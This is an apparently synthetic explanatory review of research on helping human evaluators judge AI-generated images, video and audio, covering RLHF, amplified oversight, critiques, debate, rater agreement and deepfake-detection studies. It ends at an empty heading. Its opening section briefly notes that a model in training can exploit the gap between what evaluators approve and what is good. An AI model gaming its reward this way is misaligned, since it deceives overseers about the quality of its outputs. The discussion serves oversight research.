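# Using AI to help people evaluate the image, video and audio outputs of AI models

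## What is judged, who judges, and how an AI assistant can help

Companies that build generative AI models ask people to judge the pictures, video clips and speech the models produce, as well as the text they write about pictures and video. An evaluator is a person who does this work, whether for training, testing or moderation. Evaluators often judge badly, so researchers have tried giving them an assistant, meaning a second model or a detector whose output the evaluator sees while judging. Some developers let a model, called a model judge, give the verdict in the person's place. Tests of a model judge provide evidence about the model but don't show how well a person would do with help.

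Developers use people's judgements of outputs to train models, rank rival systems and decide whether a new system is fit for release. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of tuning a model to people's preferences, evaluators rate or compare outputs. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and the model being trained learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's statement of its safety plans, explains that this method is appealing because rating an output is cheaper and faster than making a good one by hand, and because a comparison between two outputs carries information that a single demonstration lacks.

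Errors made at this stage carry over into training. A reward model learns what people approve of, which isn't quite the same as what is good, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a model in training can exploit the difference. The Google DeepMind paper notes that reward models for text tend to favour long answers, perhaps because evaluators reward informative answers, which happen to be long, or perhaps because tired evaluators assume that longer is better. Similarly, if evaluators of images like crisp, colourful pictures and don't count fingers, training will reward such pictures even when they show the wrong number of fingers. *Open Problems* lists lack of interest, fading attention and time pressure as causes of evaluators' errors, and adds that knowledge workers increasingly pass such work to a chatbot, which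 defeats the purpose of asking a person.

### What evaluators look at, and what they must decide

Some outputs are media, such as a generated picture, a clip or a cloned voice. Others are text about media, such as a caption or an answer to a question about a chart. This text usually comes from a vision-language model, which takes images or video together with text and answers in text. An evaluator can inspect a generated clip directly, but has to check a caption against the picture it describes, and any mistake is in the text rather than the picture. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) uses a task that involves evaluating text about media. Participants had to judge whether an AI system's answer about a video got the objects, the actions and their order right. They then chose, for a similar task, whether to refuse the system's help,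 use it while keeping control, or hand the task over entirely.

An evaluator may also need to judge whether an output is genuine or made by a model, whether it is faithful to the prompt or the source, whether it is good, and whether it is safe to publish. The same output can easily pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose someone asks a video model for a clip of a mayor announcing her resignation. The clip isn't genuine, but it may be faithful to the prompt and well made, and a moderator would still have reason to remove it. A real recording of a car crash is genuine but may break a platform's rules. A tool that detects synthetic speech therefore helps only with the question of whether an output is genuine.

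The questions also differ in what counts as a right answer. Researchers score judgements against a correct answer, which they call the ground truth. They normally know the ground truth for genuineness because they made or collected the fakes themselves. Carefully comparing an output with its prompt or source will usually settle whether it is faithful, although prompts leave a lot unspecified. Quality and safety often have no ground truth of this kind, so researchers rely instead on experts, a written policy, or how far many evaluators agree.

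### Why pictures, video and sound are hard to judge

An artifact is a visible or audible flaw introduced by the generating process, and it can be small or brief. If a hand passes through a cup for four frames of a 24-frame-per-second video, the flaw is visible for a sixth of a second. An evaluator can skim a page of text, but watching ten one-minute clips takes ten minutes, and rewatching them takes another ten.

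Sound and picture sometimes also need to be checked against each other. In the *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), a benchmark for models that can answer in several media at once, one prompt comes from somebody learning to crochet. Its checklist covers whether the video demonstrates how to move the fingers, yarn and hook, whether the images show crochet patterns, and whether the audio pronounces "crochet" correctly. A person or a model judge can mark each medium separately, which keeps the job manageable. But according to a footnote, some prompts would need a joint check, for instance of whether generated audio and video are aligned. Without one, a clip could pass every item on its separate lists even if the voice ran half a second behind the lips.

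Evaluators may also lack words for what they notice. Retouchers and sound engineers have terms for specific flaws, but most people can report only that the skin looks odd or the voice sounds flat, which gives a developer little to act on. The Google DeepMind paper describes a similar problem with models, which may act on statistical patterns that have no short description in ordinary language. A detector could correctly identify a voice as synthetic without giving the listener a reason they could check.

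### Forms of help

Most proposals for help start from the idea that checking a flaw is easier than finding it. The Google DeepMind paper illustrates this with a legal contract of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify the whole thing, but if a second AI system picks out a few suspect lines, a person can quickly judge whether those lines are a mistake. With a video, the equivalent would be to send the evaluator to the fourteenth second and the left hand. An assistant can present its help in at least six ways:

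- A verdict is the assistant's own answer, sometimes with a degree of confidence. A phone displays "probably synthetic" while a voicemail plays.
- A highlighted region shows the evaluator where to look. A red box surrounds the sixth finger in an advertisement.
- Evidence is material that the evaluator can weigh independently. The assistant puts the original news photograph next to the altered copy.
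- A draft for correction spares the evaluator a blank page. The assistant captions a holiday video, and its owner fixes the name of the beach.
- A critique is a written statement of what is wrong and, ideally, how to correct it. "The car is blue, but its reflection in the shop window is red."
- In a debate, two models argue for different answers before a judge who knows or sees less than they do. One argues that a photograph shows dawn and points to the empty street; the other argues for dusk and points to the lit windows.

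Researchers compare debate with consultancy, a simpler method in which one model argues for one answer and the judge hears no opponent. Debate adds the opponent because a critique can be wrong, and an evaluator who couldn't find a flaw in an output may not be able to check a critique of it either.

These forms differ in how strongly they influence the evaluator's judgment. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about helping people check facts, Bridgers (2024) observed that a more helpful way of presenting information may also be more leading. A verdict alone saves the evaluator the most work but gives them the least to check. The Google DeepMind paper warns that an evaluator who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might defer every time, in which case the person adds nothing to the evaluation.

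An alternative to showing people AI help is to have a model judge the cases on which its confidence is high and have people judge the rest. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) call this "hybridization" in *Human-AI Complementarity*, and reserve the term "rater assistance" for help that a person sees.

### Measuring whether the help works

Uplift is an evaluator's accuracy with the assistant's help minus their accuracy without it. Complementarity is a stricter standard, which requires the person and the assistant together to do better than either does alone.

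An assistant can provide uplift without complementarity. In an invented example, an evaluator sorts 100 pictures into genuine and generated and gets 70 right. The assistant alone gets 80 right, and the evaluator gets 75 right when shown the assistant's verdicts. The uplift is five percentage points, but there is no complementarity, because the assistant is more accurate on its own. A report that gave only the uplift would sound encouraging, even though anyone who cared only about accuracy would do better to use the assistant's verdicts without the evaluator.

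Bridgers recommends splitting such results according to whether the assistant was right. Suppose the evaluator in the invented example, working alone, would have been right on 56 of the 80 pictures that the assistant gets right, and on 14 of the 20 that it gets wrong. With help, the evaluator is right on 70 of the first group and 5 of the second, a difference that the overall score of 75 out of 100 does not show. The help has therefore added 14 correct answers in the first group and lost 9 in the second. Over-reliance means accepting the assistant's answer when it is wrong. It happens here on 15 pictures, 6 of which the evaluator would have got wrong anyway. Under-reliance means answering wrongly even though the assistant was right, and it happens on 10 pictures.

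Code review provides a real example similar to the invented case. OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques of model-written code, helped people catch more bugs than they caught unaided. But according to Jain and colleagues, people working with the model did no better than the model alone. They also cite a review which found that teams of people and AI often do worse than one of the two alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper about how the bias affects human oversight, notes that the benefits of working with an AI system depend heavily on the task. A good result with one form of help on one task is therefore weak evidence about another task, even a similar one.

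None of these measures works without ground truth. Where it is missing, researchers often report inter-rater agreement, which is how far evaluators give the same judgement beyond what chance would produce. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement that researchers observe and $D_e$ is the disagreement they would expect by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and negative values mean that evaluators disagree more than they would by chance. The correction for chance matters a lot when one answer is rare. Suppose two moderators look at 100 clips and each marks 10 as unsafe, but only 5 clips are marked by both. They disagree on 10 clips, so their raw agreement is 90%. But they would be expected to disagree on about 18 by chance, so alpha is a little under 0.45. High agreement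 also doesn't show that the evaluators are right, because they will all judge a good enough fake to be genuine.

### Origins in text

The idea of using AI to help evaluators developed around text, under the name scalable oversight, which refers to methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) used the term for a problem of limited time. A user could say how well a robot had cleaned after inspecting its work for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training example, so developers settle for quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. By 2022, researchers were using the term for the harder problem of supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. Evaluators of media face both problems, since a moderator may have too little time to review a thousand clips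 and a listener may be unable to hear that a voice is synthetic.

Partly for this reason, Google DeepMind's safety team prefers the term "amplified oversight". Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, explain that "scalable" may suggest covering many situations, as monitoring does. They want the supervision of any single situation to be as close as possible to what a person would provide if they fully understood why the AI system produced its output. "Augmented oversight" is a looser term for the same family of methods.

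The field is still mostly research. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that most of their team's effort in this area goes into debate experiments that have not yet been published. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using these protocols in production.

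Two experiments from 2022 provided early evidence that help from an AI assistant can work. Both used models that are weak by present standards, so their designs are now more useful than their scores.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model at OpenAI to write critiques. They gave evaluators summaries that each covered one topic from a longer passage, and asked for as many criticisms as the evaluators could think of. Some evaluators worked alone. Others saw up to eight of the model's critiques, sorted by how helpful the model estimated they were, and could adopt any of them with a click and edit the wording. The summaries came from the same model, from people writing honestly, and from people who had planted a flaw that was hard to spot.

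Evaluators with help found about 50% more flaws and took only a little longer. The higher count alone doesn't show that the help worked, because people might have been clicking on bad critiques. But each writer of a misleading summary had recorded the intended flaw, and evaluators found it 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The criticisms were also nearly as likely to be valid, with the writers accepting 71% of those made with help and 73% of those made without.

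The experiment measured how many flaws people find, which is only part of judging an output. Saunders and colleagues first had evaluators compare answers, which is closer to what a reward model learns from, but found that task harder to work with. Every condition also included a person, so the experiment could show whether assistance helped people (uplift) but not whether a person and the model together did better than the model alone (complementarity). They also found that the model was better at recognizing that an answer was flawed than at stating the flaw, and larger models did not clearly close this gap. People who rely on a model's critiques may therefore miss flaws that the model can detect.

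Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested something plainer. They let people chat with an unreliable assistant and see what they could get out of it. The design, "sandwiching", comes from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Experimenters pick a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary participants and less capable than experts, leave the participants to manage without expert help, and use expert answers only to score the result. Each participant worked on one of two multiple-choice tasks, answering 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it. One task drew on MMLU, a collection of exam questions up to professional level. The other drew on QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words, and here participants had five minutes per question, too little to read the story. The accuracies,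 in per cent, were these:

| | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed story questions (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

On both tasks, people using the model beat the model's best result by nearly ten points, and beat unaided people by 18 and 28 points. This is complementarity, which CriticGPT's reviewers did not achieve. However, each task had only five participants, and the researchers dropped one from each group because that person, unaided, had outscored the model (84% on the exam questions, 89% on the stories). The exclusion makes sense for studying people who need help, but Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that it also makes it harder to observe cases where the assistant has nothing to offer.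 Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which doesn't happen in real oversight. They sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident. When the group's weighted vote on the exam questions reached 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed, it was right 81% of the time.

The participants' notes are perhaps the most useful part for anyone thinking about media. On the stories, one participant's most reliable method was to ask the model for a quotation containing the answer. Others searched the story for a keyword the model had mentioned. On the exam questions, participants asked about each option separately, restarting the conversation in between, and looked for inconsistencies. In effect, they were using the assistant to get evidence rather than verdicts. Quoting and searching work well with text, but a generated picture or a cloned voice often gives the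 evaluator no sentence to quote and no original to search.

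## How well people judge generated images and videos without help

An evaluator may have to judge how good a generated picture is, or whether a model made a given picture. Researchers usually measure judgments of quality by agreement and judgments of origin by accuracy. Unaided people do rather badly at both, though how badly depends heavily on how experimenters ask the question and which pictures they choose.

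### Scores, brushes and word-by-word questions

Researchers usually collect judgements of quality by asking people for a score. In *EvalMuse-40K*, Han, Fan and colleagues (2024) had three annotators score how well each of 40,000 generated images matched its prompt, from 1 to 5, and say yes or no to each element of the prompt. If the scores for an image differed by two points or more, they collected further scores, up to six in all, and took the average. This is sensible if annotators make random mistakes, but it helps less if they interpret the question differently.

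*Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues, 2026) changed the question annotators were asked instead of adding more annotators. Six professional annotators with postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning judged images from three openly available models, FLUX.1-dev, FLUX.2-dev and Z-Image-Turbo. The same six people used every format, so differences in results between formats couldn't come from using different annotators. Each comparison used 30 prompts, and each model generated one image per prompt.

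For artifacts, the annotators scored each image from 1 to 5 for realism and freedom from flaws. They also painted over the flawed regions with a digital brush, and the researchers calculated the fraction of pixels painted. Evaluators might agree more about where a flaw is than about the score, because scoring also requires each of them to decide how much the flaw matters. Suppose a picture of a cyclist looks fine except that the front wheel has melted into the kerb. One evaluator gives it a 2 because the wheel ruins it, and another gives it a 4 because everything else is good, but both would paint over the wheel.

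For text inside images, such as shop signs, the annotators used three formats. They said yes or no to whether the text was right, scored it, or marked each expected word as correct or incorrect. In the word-by-word format they could also mark the gaps between words where the model had inserted something extra. The researchers then computed

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\max(0,\; N_{\text{correct}} - N_{\text{extra}})}{N_{\text{words}}}$$

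where $N_{\text{correct}}$ is the number of correct words, $N_{\text{extra}}$ the number of gaps with unwanted text and $N_{\text{words}}$ the number of words the prompt asked for. If a sign should read "FRESH BREAD DAILY" and instead reads "FRESH BRAED DAILY DAILY", two words are right and one is extra, so the sign gets one third. A yes-or-no question would put it in the same class as a sign full of gibberish.

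The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for each format with its 95% confidence interval. The last column gives the share of images on which two annotators differed by at least 40% of the scale, which is two points on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What annotators judged | Format | Alpha | 95% interval | Extreme disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifacts | Score | 0.39 | 0.27–0.50 | 62.2% |
| Artifacts | Brush | 0.82 | 0.56–0.89 | 0% |
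| Text in the image | Yes or no | 0.63 | 0.47–0.75 | 28.75% |
| Text in the image | Score | 0.81 | 0.71–0.86 | 18.75% |
| Text in the image | Word by word | 0.89 | 0.79–0.94 | 3.9% |

When scoring artifacts, two specialists differed by at least two points on most images. Even with six annotators, agreement on scores still depended heavily on which annotators the researchers sampled, while the brush results were stable with four.

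The evidence for word-by-word questions is weaker than the evidence for the brush. Eldesokey and colleagues write that 30 prompts were enough to clearly separate the intervals of competing formats, but the intervals for scoring text and for marking it word by word overlap. Most of the gain comes from dropping the yes-or-no question. The last column is also biased against the yes-or-no question, because a yes and a no are always as far apart as the scale allows, so a single dissenter is enough to make the disagreement extreme.

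### What the agreement is worth

These figures measure agreement, not accuracy. If all six annotators had missed a shadow falling the wrong way, they would still have agreed perfectly. The annotators were also computer-vision researchers with similar training, so they may have agreed partly because they share a sense of what counts as an artifact, which a moderator or crowd worker might not have.

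The brush figure of 0.82 measures agreement about how much of the image was flawed, not where the flaws were. Eldesokey and colleagues reduced each painted mask to the share of the image it covered, so two annotators who painted different hands would count as agreeing if the hands were the same size. Maps of the overlapping masks suggest that annotators picked the same places when a defect was obvious and disagreed about compression marks and reflections, but these maps are only examples.

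Painted area is also a poor guide to how bad a flaw is. A sixth finger takes up very little of a picture, while a slightly waxy wall can take up a third of it. A missing leg may leave nothing to paint over, as the paper acknowledges. Painting therefore measures roughly how much of the picture looks damaged, whereas the score rated realism as a whole. Some of the rise in alpha probably comes from replacing a hard question with an easier one, so the rise isn't evidence that people became better at judging realism. The easier question may well be more useful to developers, who can do more with a flaw marked on a wheel than with a score of 2 out of 5.

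The 0% rate of extreme disagreement is especially suspect. In a later comparison of four image models, brush scores ranged from 0.995 to 0.998 out of a maximum of 1, which suggests that annotators had painted well under 1% of the average image. That comparison used different prompts, but if the painted areas in the main test were similarly small, two annotators could hardly have differed by 40% of the picture, and a rate of zero would be almost guaranteed. A set of pictures in which everyone had a sixth finger could also get similar scores, because the extra fingers would cover so little of each image. The high scores are therefore weak support for the paper's conclusion that recent models have largely solved low-level artifacts.

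The choice of prompts also matters, because the researchers picked ones that commonly produce artifacts, involving people, vehicles, animals, actions and text. Alpha compares the annotators' disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, which is smaller when the images are all alike. On ordinary output, where more of the images are nearly clean, the same annotators working just as carefully could get a lower alpha. A few badly damaged images may account for much of the agreement on area, which would also fit the wide interval around the brush result.

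A cautious reader of the paper might still take the low figure for scores seriously, because most of these objections apply to the brush. A developer who trains a reward model on single scores for artifacts is training it partly on evaluators' personal views of how much a flaw such as a melted wheel matters.

### Telling generated media from real

In other experiments, participants judge only whether an image or video is genuine, so the results can measure their accuracy at that task but not how well they judge quality or faithfulness to a prompt.

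In the hardest of the image tests, people did only slightly better than chance. For *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) mixed photographs of men and women with pictures that Midjourney v7 had made from the photographs' captions. He ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results. Over 233 sessions of 20 images, 165 users answered correctly 53.76% of the time. Accuracy on individual images ranged from 26% to 87%.

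Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested people on images that had not been hand-picked. They collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. A language model described each photograph, and six image generators each made one picture from every description. The 136 participants, who were not recruited for forensic expertise, each judged ten real and ten generated images. They got 64.8% right, with similar accuracy on real and generated images.

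Edited photographs pose a slightly different problem, because most of the picture is real. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, showed 153 people a mix of untouched photographs and ones in which fairly old models had filled in one region. Participants were right on 71.6% of the untouched photographs, 63.8% of the ordinary edits and 56.2% of the hardest edits, in which everything outside the edited region was identical to the original. Even on the hardest edits they did better than the paper suggests when it calls that result close to guessing. They called only 28.4% of the untouched photographs edited, so someone who guessed "edited" at that rate would have caught only 28.4% of the edits.

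The same study suggests that people sometimes detect an edit by noticing changes outside the edited area. In portraits where the edit was away from the face, they caught 70.6% of ordinary edits but only 55.1% of the hardest ones. The ordinary edits had also slightly distorted the face, and people seem to have noticed. On indoor scenes without faces, the two rates were almost the same.

*Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) showed 87 people 18 real and 18 generated video clips, all silent and about ten seconds long. Participants could replay the clips as often as they liked, and were right 60% of the time. They recognised as generated 79% of the clips that Lightricks' LTX Video had animated from a still image, 49% of those in which Alibaba's Wan VACE had extended real footage beyond its frame, and 43% of those that Google's Veo 3 had made from text alone. Each technique used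 a different model and had only six clips, so the experiment can't separate the effects of technique and model.

In a study by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers called 43% of the generated clips real and 36% of the real clips generated. These totals suggest a slight lean towards assuming a clip is real, although the researchers conclude that viewers lean towards assuming it is synthetic. Viewers did, however, accept only about 48% of the real footage of natural scenery as real.

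A much larger test had similar results. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), three reviewers judged each video in a set of 1,812 real videos and 16,038 generated ones from nine sources. They could also look at a sheet of 16 frames. They were right in 71.9% of judgements on real videos and 60.3% on generated ones. Detecting face-swap videos and detecting cloned voices are different tasks, with separate results.

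| Source | Generated material | Correct on real | Correct on generated or edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavão | Midjourney v7, most convincing images kept | 55.8% | 51.8% |
| Tan and colleagues | Six image generators, no selection | 64.2% | 65.4% |
| Nebioglu and colleagues | Photographs with one region filled in | 71.6% | 63.8% ordinary, 56.2% hardest |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Veo 3, LTX and Wan clips, best ones kept | 64% | 57% |
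| *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* | Crisis videos from nine sources | 71.9% | 60.3% |

### Why these figures don't form a trend

Sorting such results by date doesn't show how fast people are losing the ability to spot fakes, mainly because the choice of generator can affect detection rates more than everything else. Participants in Tan and colleagues' experiment caught 93.0% of the images from Qwen-Image-Plus and 48.5% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, although both models worked from the same descriptions. Without the two easiest generators, the average detection rate across the other four is about 54%, not far from Pavão's figure. An experimenter could therefore have reported that people are fairly good or very bad at spotting fakes just by changing the list of models.

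Experimenters also set the difficulty when they choose individual items. Pavão deliberately kept the most convincing fakes, arguing that people who post generated pictures do the same, and Sarfraz and colleagues kept the best of several candidate clips. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) tested 58 videos on 100 people and chose the final 42 with the help of a Rasch model, a statistical method that estimates each item's difficulty separately from each person's ability. This is good practice for an experiment about overconfidence, but it means that average accuracy on the final set partly reflects the selection.

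Measured accuracy depends just as much on which real items a test includes. Among the dispute photographs, participants wrongly rejected 51.3% of real receipts but 27.5% of real pictures of product defects. With a larger share of receipts among the real photographs, the same participants would have scored lower.

Scoring also differs between studies. The crisis-video study counted "uncertain" as a wrong answer, while Tan and colleagues left such answers out. Leaving them out of the crisis-video results would raise accuracy on generated videos from 60.3% to about 64%. Viewing conditions varied too. For example, Tan and colleagues disabled zooming, and Sarfraz and colleagues removed the sound, which may contain signs that a clip was generated.

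To show a real trend in people's accuracy, similar people would have to judge comparable material under the same rules, year after year, as new generators came out. The closest thing to this may be a Reddit community whose members judge one another's pictures and videos. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) compares the community's collective verdict on each post with the poster's own answer. The verdict was right on 72.3% of 285 posts, while always answering "real" would have been right on 58%. Members reach these verdicts together after discussion, so the results don't measure how well one person can judge alone.

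Over about a year, the community became more likely to call real posts AI-generated. It also seemed to get better at catching AI-generated posts, although that change fell just short of statistical significance. Elmas describes overall accuracy as declining, but his regression shows no significant change. The community seems to have become more suspicious without getting much better at telling real posts from AI-generated ones. The mix of posts was also changing during this time.

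### What an assistant would have to supply

The simplest help an AI assistant could give is to show people where the flaws are. The brush experiment offers some hope that this would work, since specialists who disagreed about a picture's overall score agreed much better on how much of it was flawed. But the specialists found the flaws themselves, and nobody tested whether pointing to a region helps someone who has missed a flaw there.

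Asking people to look harder may not be enough to make them more accurate. Slower answers were more often right in Pavão's test but more often wrong in Tan and colleagues' test, where accuracy fell from 72.0% in the fastest fifth of answers to 60.6% in the slowest. Neither experiment assigned viewing times, so people may simply have taken longer on difficult pictures.

Pointing out details in an image can also do harm. Participants who wrongly rejected real receipts cited creases, warping and uneven alignment, all of which are normal in a photograph of crumpled paper. An assistant that highlighted the creases would have encouraged the mistake. These participants needed to know what a real receipt looks like in a bad photograph.

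Evaluators can also lack the words to explain their judgments. About one in five of the written reasons in that experiment appealed to intuition, with remarks such as "looks real, but feels off". Eldesokey and colleagues found that annotators without an art background struggled to say whether a picture matched a painter's style, even with examples beside it. The researchers suggest giving annotators hints about what to compare, such as brush strokes, colour intensity and composition. A well-designed form also helps, because an evaluator who has to check each word on a sign doesn't need to work out how to describe bad text. Video has a professional vocabulary that most evaluators don't know.

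Sometimes an evaluator lacks a fact that looking longer won't provide. When Eldesokey and colleagues asked about landmarks, artistic styles and named characters or products, annotators answered "unsure" 63% of the time. When annotators saw three reference images next to the generated one, that rate fell to 2.5%. Agreement between annotators (alpha) rose from 0.47 to 0.57, and to 0.64 when they could grade the similarity instead of answering yes or no, but the intervals overlap. The references clearly made people more willing to answer. These results don't show whether the answers were right, and a badly chosen reference could produce confident mistakes.

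The best fakes may have no visible sign that they were generated. Models might pick up signals that people miss, and Tan and colleagues tested four general-purpose models from late 2025 on the same images, without showing participants the models' answers. The models never called a real photograph synthetic, but they caught only 44.1% of the generated images on average, and 5.9% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. An evaluator shown such verdicts would have good reason to trust "synthetic" but little reason to trust "real". On 15.2% of the images, both the people and most of the models were wrong.

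In those cases the useful evidence may lie outside the picture, such as in an earlier copy or the account that first posted it. Reddit users seldom look for it. In Elmas's sample of comments that gave reasons, 70.5% named something visible or audible in the item and 3.9% traced its source. Yet sources appeared in 20.6% of the automated summaries of whole discussions. Elmas's explanation is that one person who finds the original can settle the question for everyone else. The comparison is loose, because most of the summaries covered posts whose true answer nobody had verified, and the community's rules discourage posting sources when the submitter already knows the answer. Still, an assistant could search for an earlier copy of every item, and an evaluator could check the result by opening the link.

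## Deepfake videos: showing viewers a detector's verdict

The simplest way to help someone judge whether a video is genuine is to run a detector on it and show them the result. Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, and several other groups have since reanalysed their data. Across two studies, 15,016 people watched real videos and deepfakes and judged only whether videos were genuine. A deepfake is a video in which a neural network has swapped one person's face for another's, or altered a face to make the person seem to say something they never said.

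According to the abstract, people who saw the detector's prediction were more accurate than either people alone or the detector alone, which would be complementarity. On the same videos, this holds for a crowd's averaged answers, but not for one person watching one video.

### The videos and the order of steps

Nearly all the videos came from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest that ran from 2019 to 2020 with a million dollars in prize money. Each ten-second clip shows an unknown actor saying something uncontroversial in a nondescript place, and the fakes alter only the picture. Viewers therefore couldn't rely on what they knew about the speaker or on an odd voice. The detector won the contest, which 2,116 teams entered. It finds the faces in a sample of still frames and estimates how likely the video is to be fake.

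In the first study, 5,524 visitors to a public website saw deepfakes next to their originals and tried to pick out the fake without the detector's help. Among the 882 people who saw at least ten pairs, 82% were more accurate than the detector, which scored 65% on the contest's test videos. Groh puts the average at about 80% in Scientific American's *Are You Better Than a Machine at Spotting a Deepfake?*. The comparison with the detector favors people, because the detector judged different videos, one at a time, with no original beside them. Groh and colleagues therefore leave the direct comparison to their second study.

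The second study had 9,492 participants. The researchers recruited and paid 304 of them, chosen to represent the US population, and the other 9,188 found the website themselves. After watching a single video, each participant moved a slider between "100% confidence this is NOT a DeepFake" and "100% confidence this is a DeepFake". The website then displayed the detector's estimate of the probability that the video was fake, and the participant could move the slider again. An answer counted as correct if the slider was anywhere on the correct side of the midpoint.

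The researchers drew 50 videos at random from the contest's 4,000 test videos, half of them real, and told participants about the even split. They added two real and two fake videos of Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin, which they analysed separately.

*Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022) objects that this design had only a treatment condition, and so gave no estimate of how people perform without the intervention. That seems too harsh, since every participant answered once before seeing the prediction. Still, no one answered a second time without seeing a prediction, so part of any improvement could come from thinking again. But recruited participants typically spent three seconds revising their answer, which isn't long enough to rewatch a ten-second clip.

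Another problem is that, after the first video, the "unaided" answers came from people who had already seen the detector's predictions for earlier videos. Their overall accuracy didn't change as they went along, but recruited participants became steadily more likely to call videos fake.

### Accuracy with and without the prediction

The table shows the share of correct answers on the 50 randomly drawn videos. In the crowd rows, each answer is the average slider position of everyone who judged that video.

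| Who judged | Correct |
|---|---|
| Recruited participants, before the prediction | 66% |
| Recruited participants, after the prediction | 73% |
| Visitors, before the prediction | 69% |
| Visitors who saw at least ten videos, before the prediction | 72% |
| Detector alone | 80% |
| Crowd of recruited participants, before the prediction | 76% |
| Crowd of visitors, before the prediction | 80% |
| Crowd of visitors who saw at least ten videos, before the prediction | 86% |

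Seeing the detector's prediction raised recruited participants' accuracy by seven percentage points, but they were still seven points less accurate than the detector. Without the prediction, they did worse than the detector mainly on fake videos, correctly identifying 57% of them compared with the detector's 84%. On real videos, they were right 75% of the time and the detector 76%.

Among recruited participants, 13% beat the detector, compared with 27% of visitors who saw at least ten videos and 37% of visitors who saw fewer. The 37% figure means little because a visitor who judges three clips can easily get all three right by luck.

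The evidence for complementarity comes from the crowd's average judgment. Groh and colleagues compared how many fakes each method catches at every possible rate of false alarms. By this measure, the recruited viewers' average judgment after they saw the detector's predictions beat both the detector alone and the unaided crowd. But that crowd had roughly a hundred viewers per video, which few moderation teams could afford.

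The 80% figure also understates how useful the detector was. According to the results for individual videos, it gave a probability of exactly 50% for seven of the 50 clips, which the researchers didn't count as correct, and was on the wrong side of 50% for only three. It was therefore right on 40 of the 43 clips where it favored an answer, and a viewer who saw "50%" could tell that it was no help with that clip.

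### Why later papers disagree about the detector

Later papers give the same detector an accuracy of 65% or 78%, and the original gives 80% as well. Each figure is right for a different set of videos:

- 65% is its accuracy on all 4,000 test videos in the contest.
- 80% is its accuracy on the 50 videos that Groh and colleagues drew from those 4,000.
- 78% is its accuracy on the 50 videos plus the four of political leaders. It got two of those four wrong, which makes 42 out of 54.

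A detector with a true accuracy of 65% would score this well on a random sample of 50 only about one time in fifty, so the researchers seem to have drawn a set that happened to suit it.

On the 50 videos, people scored 66% alone and 73% with the detector, while the detector alone scored 80%. A table in *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), a study of people who were not told to look for deepfakes, compares the same 66% and 73% with a detector score of 65%, which is not its score on those 50 videos. The table therefore makes it look as if people with the detector did better than the detector alone, when on the same videos they did worse.

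Nobody has tested assisted viewers on the full set of 4,000 videos. The detector makes more errors there, so people might contribute more by correcting them, but they would also see more wrong predictions.

### What happened when the prediction was wrong

Participants moved the slider after seeing the prediction in 24% of trials, and in 12% they moved it across the middle. Their accuracy rose by an average of 10.4 percentage points on the 40 videos that the detector got right and fell by 2.7 points on the other ten.

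That second number probably understates the harm a wrong prediction can do, because seven of the ten predictions were 50%, which gives viewers no information. In the worst case among the 50 videos, the detector gave a very blurry deepfake a 28% chance of being fake, and viewers' accuracy fell by 18 points.

The results were worse for the fake videos of political leaders. The detector gave the Kim deepfake a 2% chance of being fake and the Putin deepfake 8%. After participants saw these figures, their accuracy dropped from 56% to 34% on Kim and from 70% to 55% on Putin. At least 39% of the people who had been right about Kim abandoned the correct answer. Groh and colleagues suggest that the detector failed because its training videos had swapped faces, whereas these two had altered lips. Viewers could use other clues, such as whether Kim speaks English. Two videos are very little evidence,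 but fakes of political leaders are closer to what a moderator would worry about than fakes of unknown actors are.

Over-reliance is the more alarming failure, but on the 50 ordinary clips people lost far more accuracy by ignoring correct predictions than by trusting wrong ones. Their first answers were wrong about a third of the time, and they corrected only about a third of those mistakes after seeing a correct prediction. A warning not to trust the detector too much might have helped on the Kim video, but it would probably have made people less accurate on the ordinary clips. Viewers couldn't tell which situation they were in, because the detector displayed the same kind of number in both.

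### Why people and the detector err on different videos

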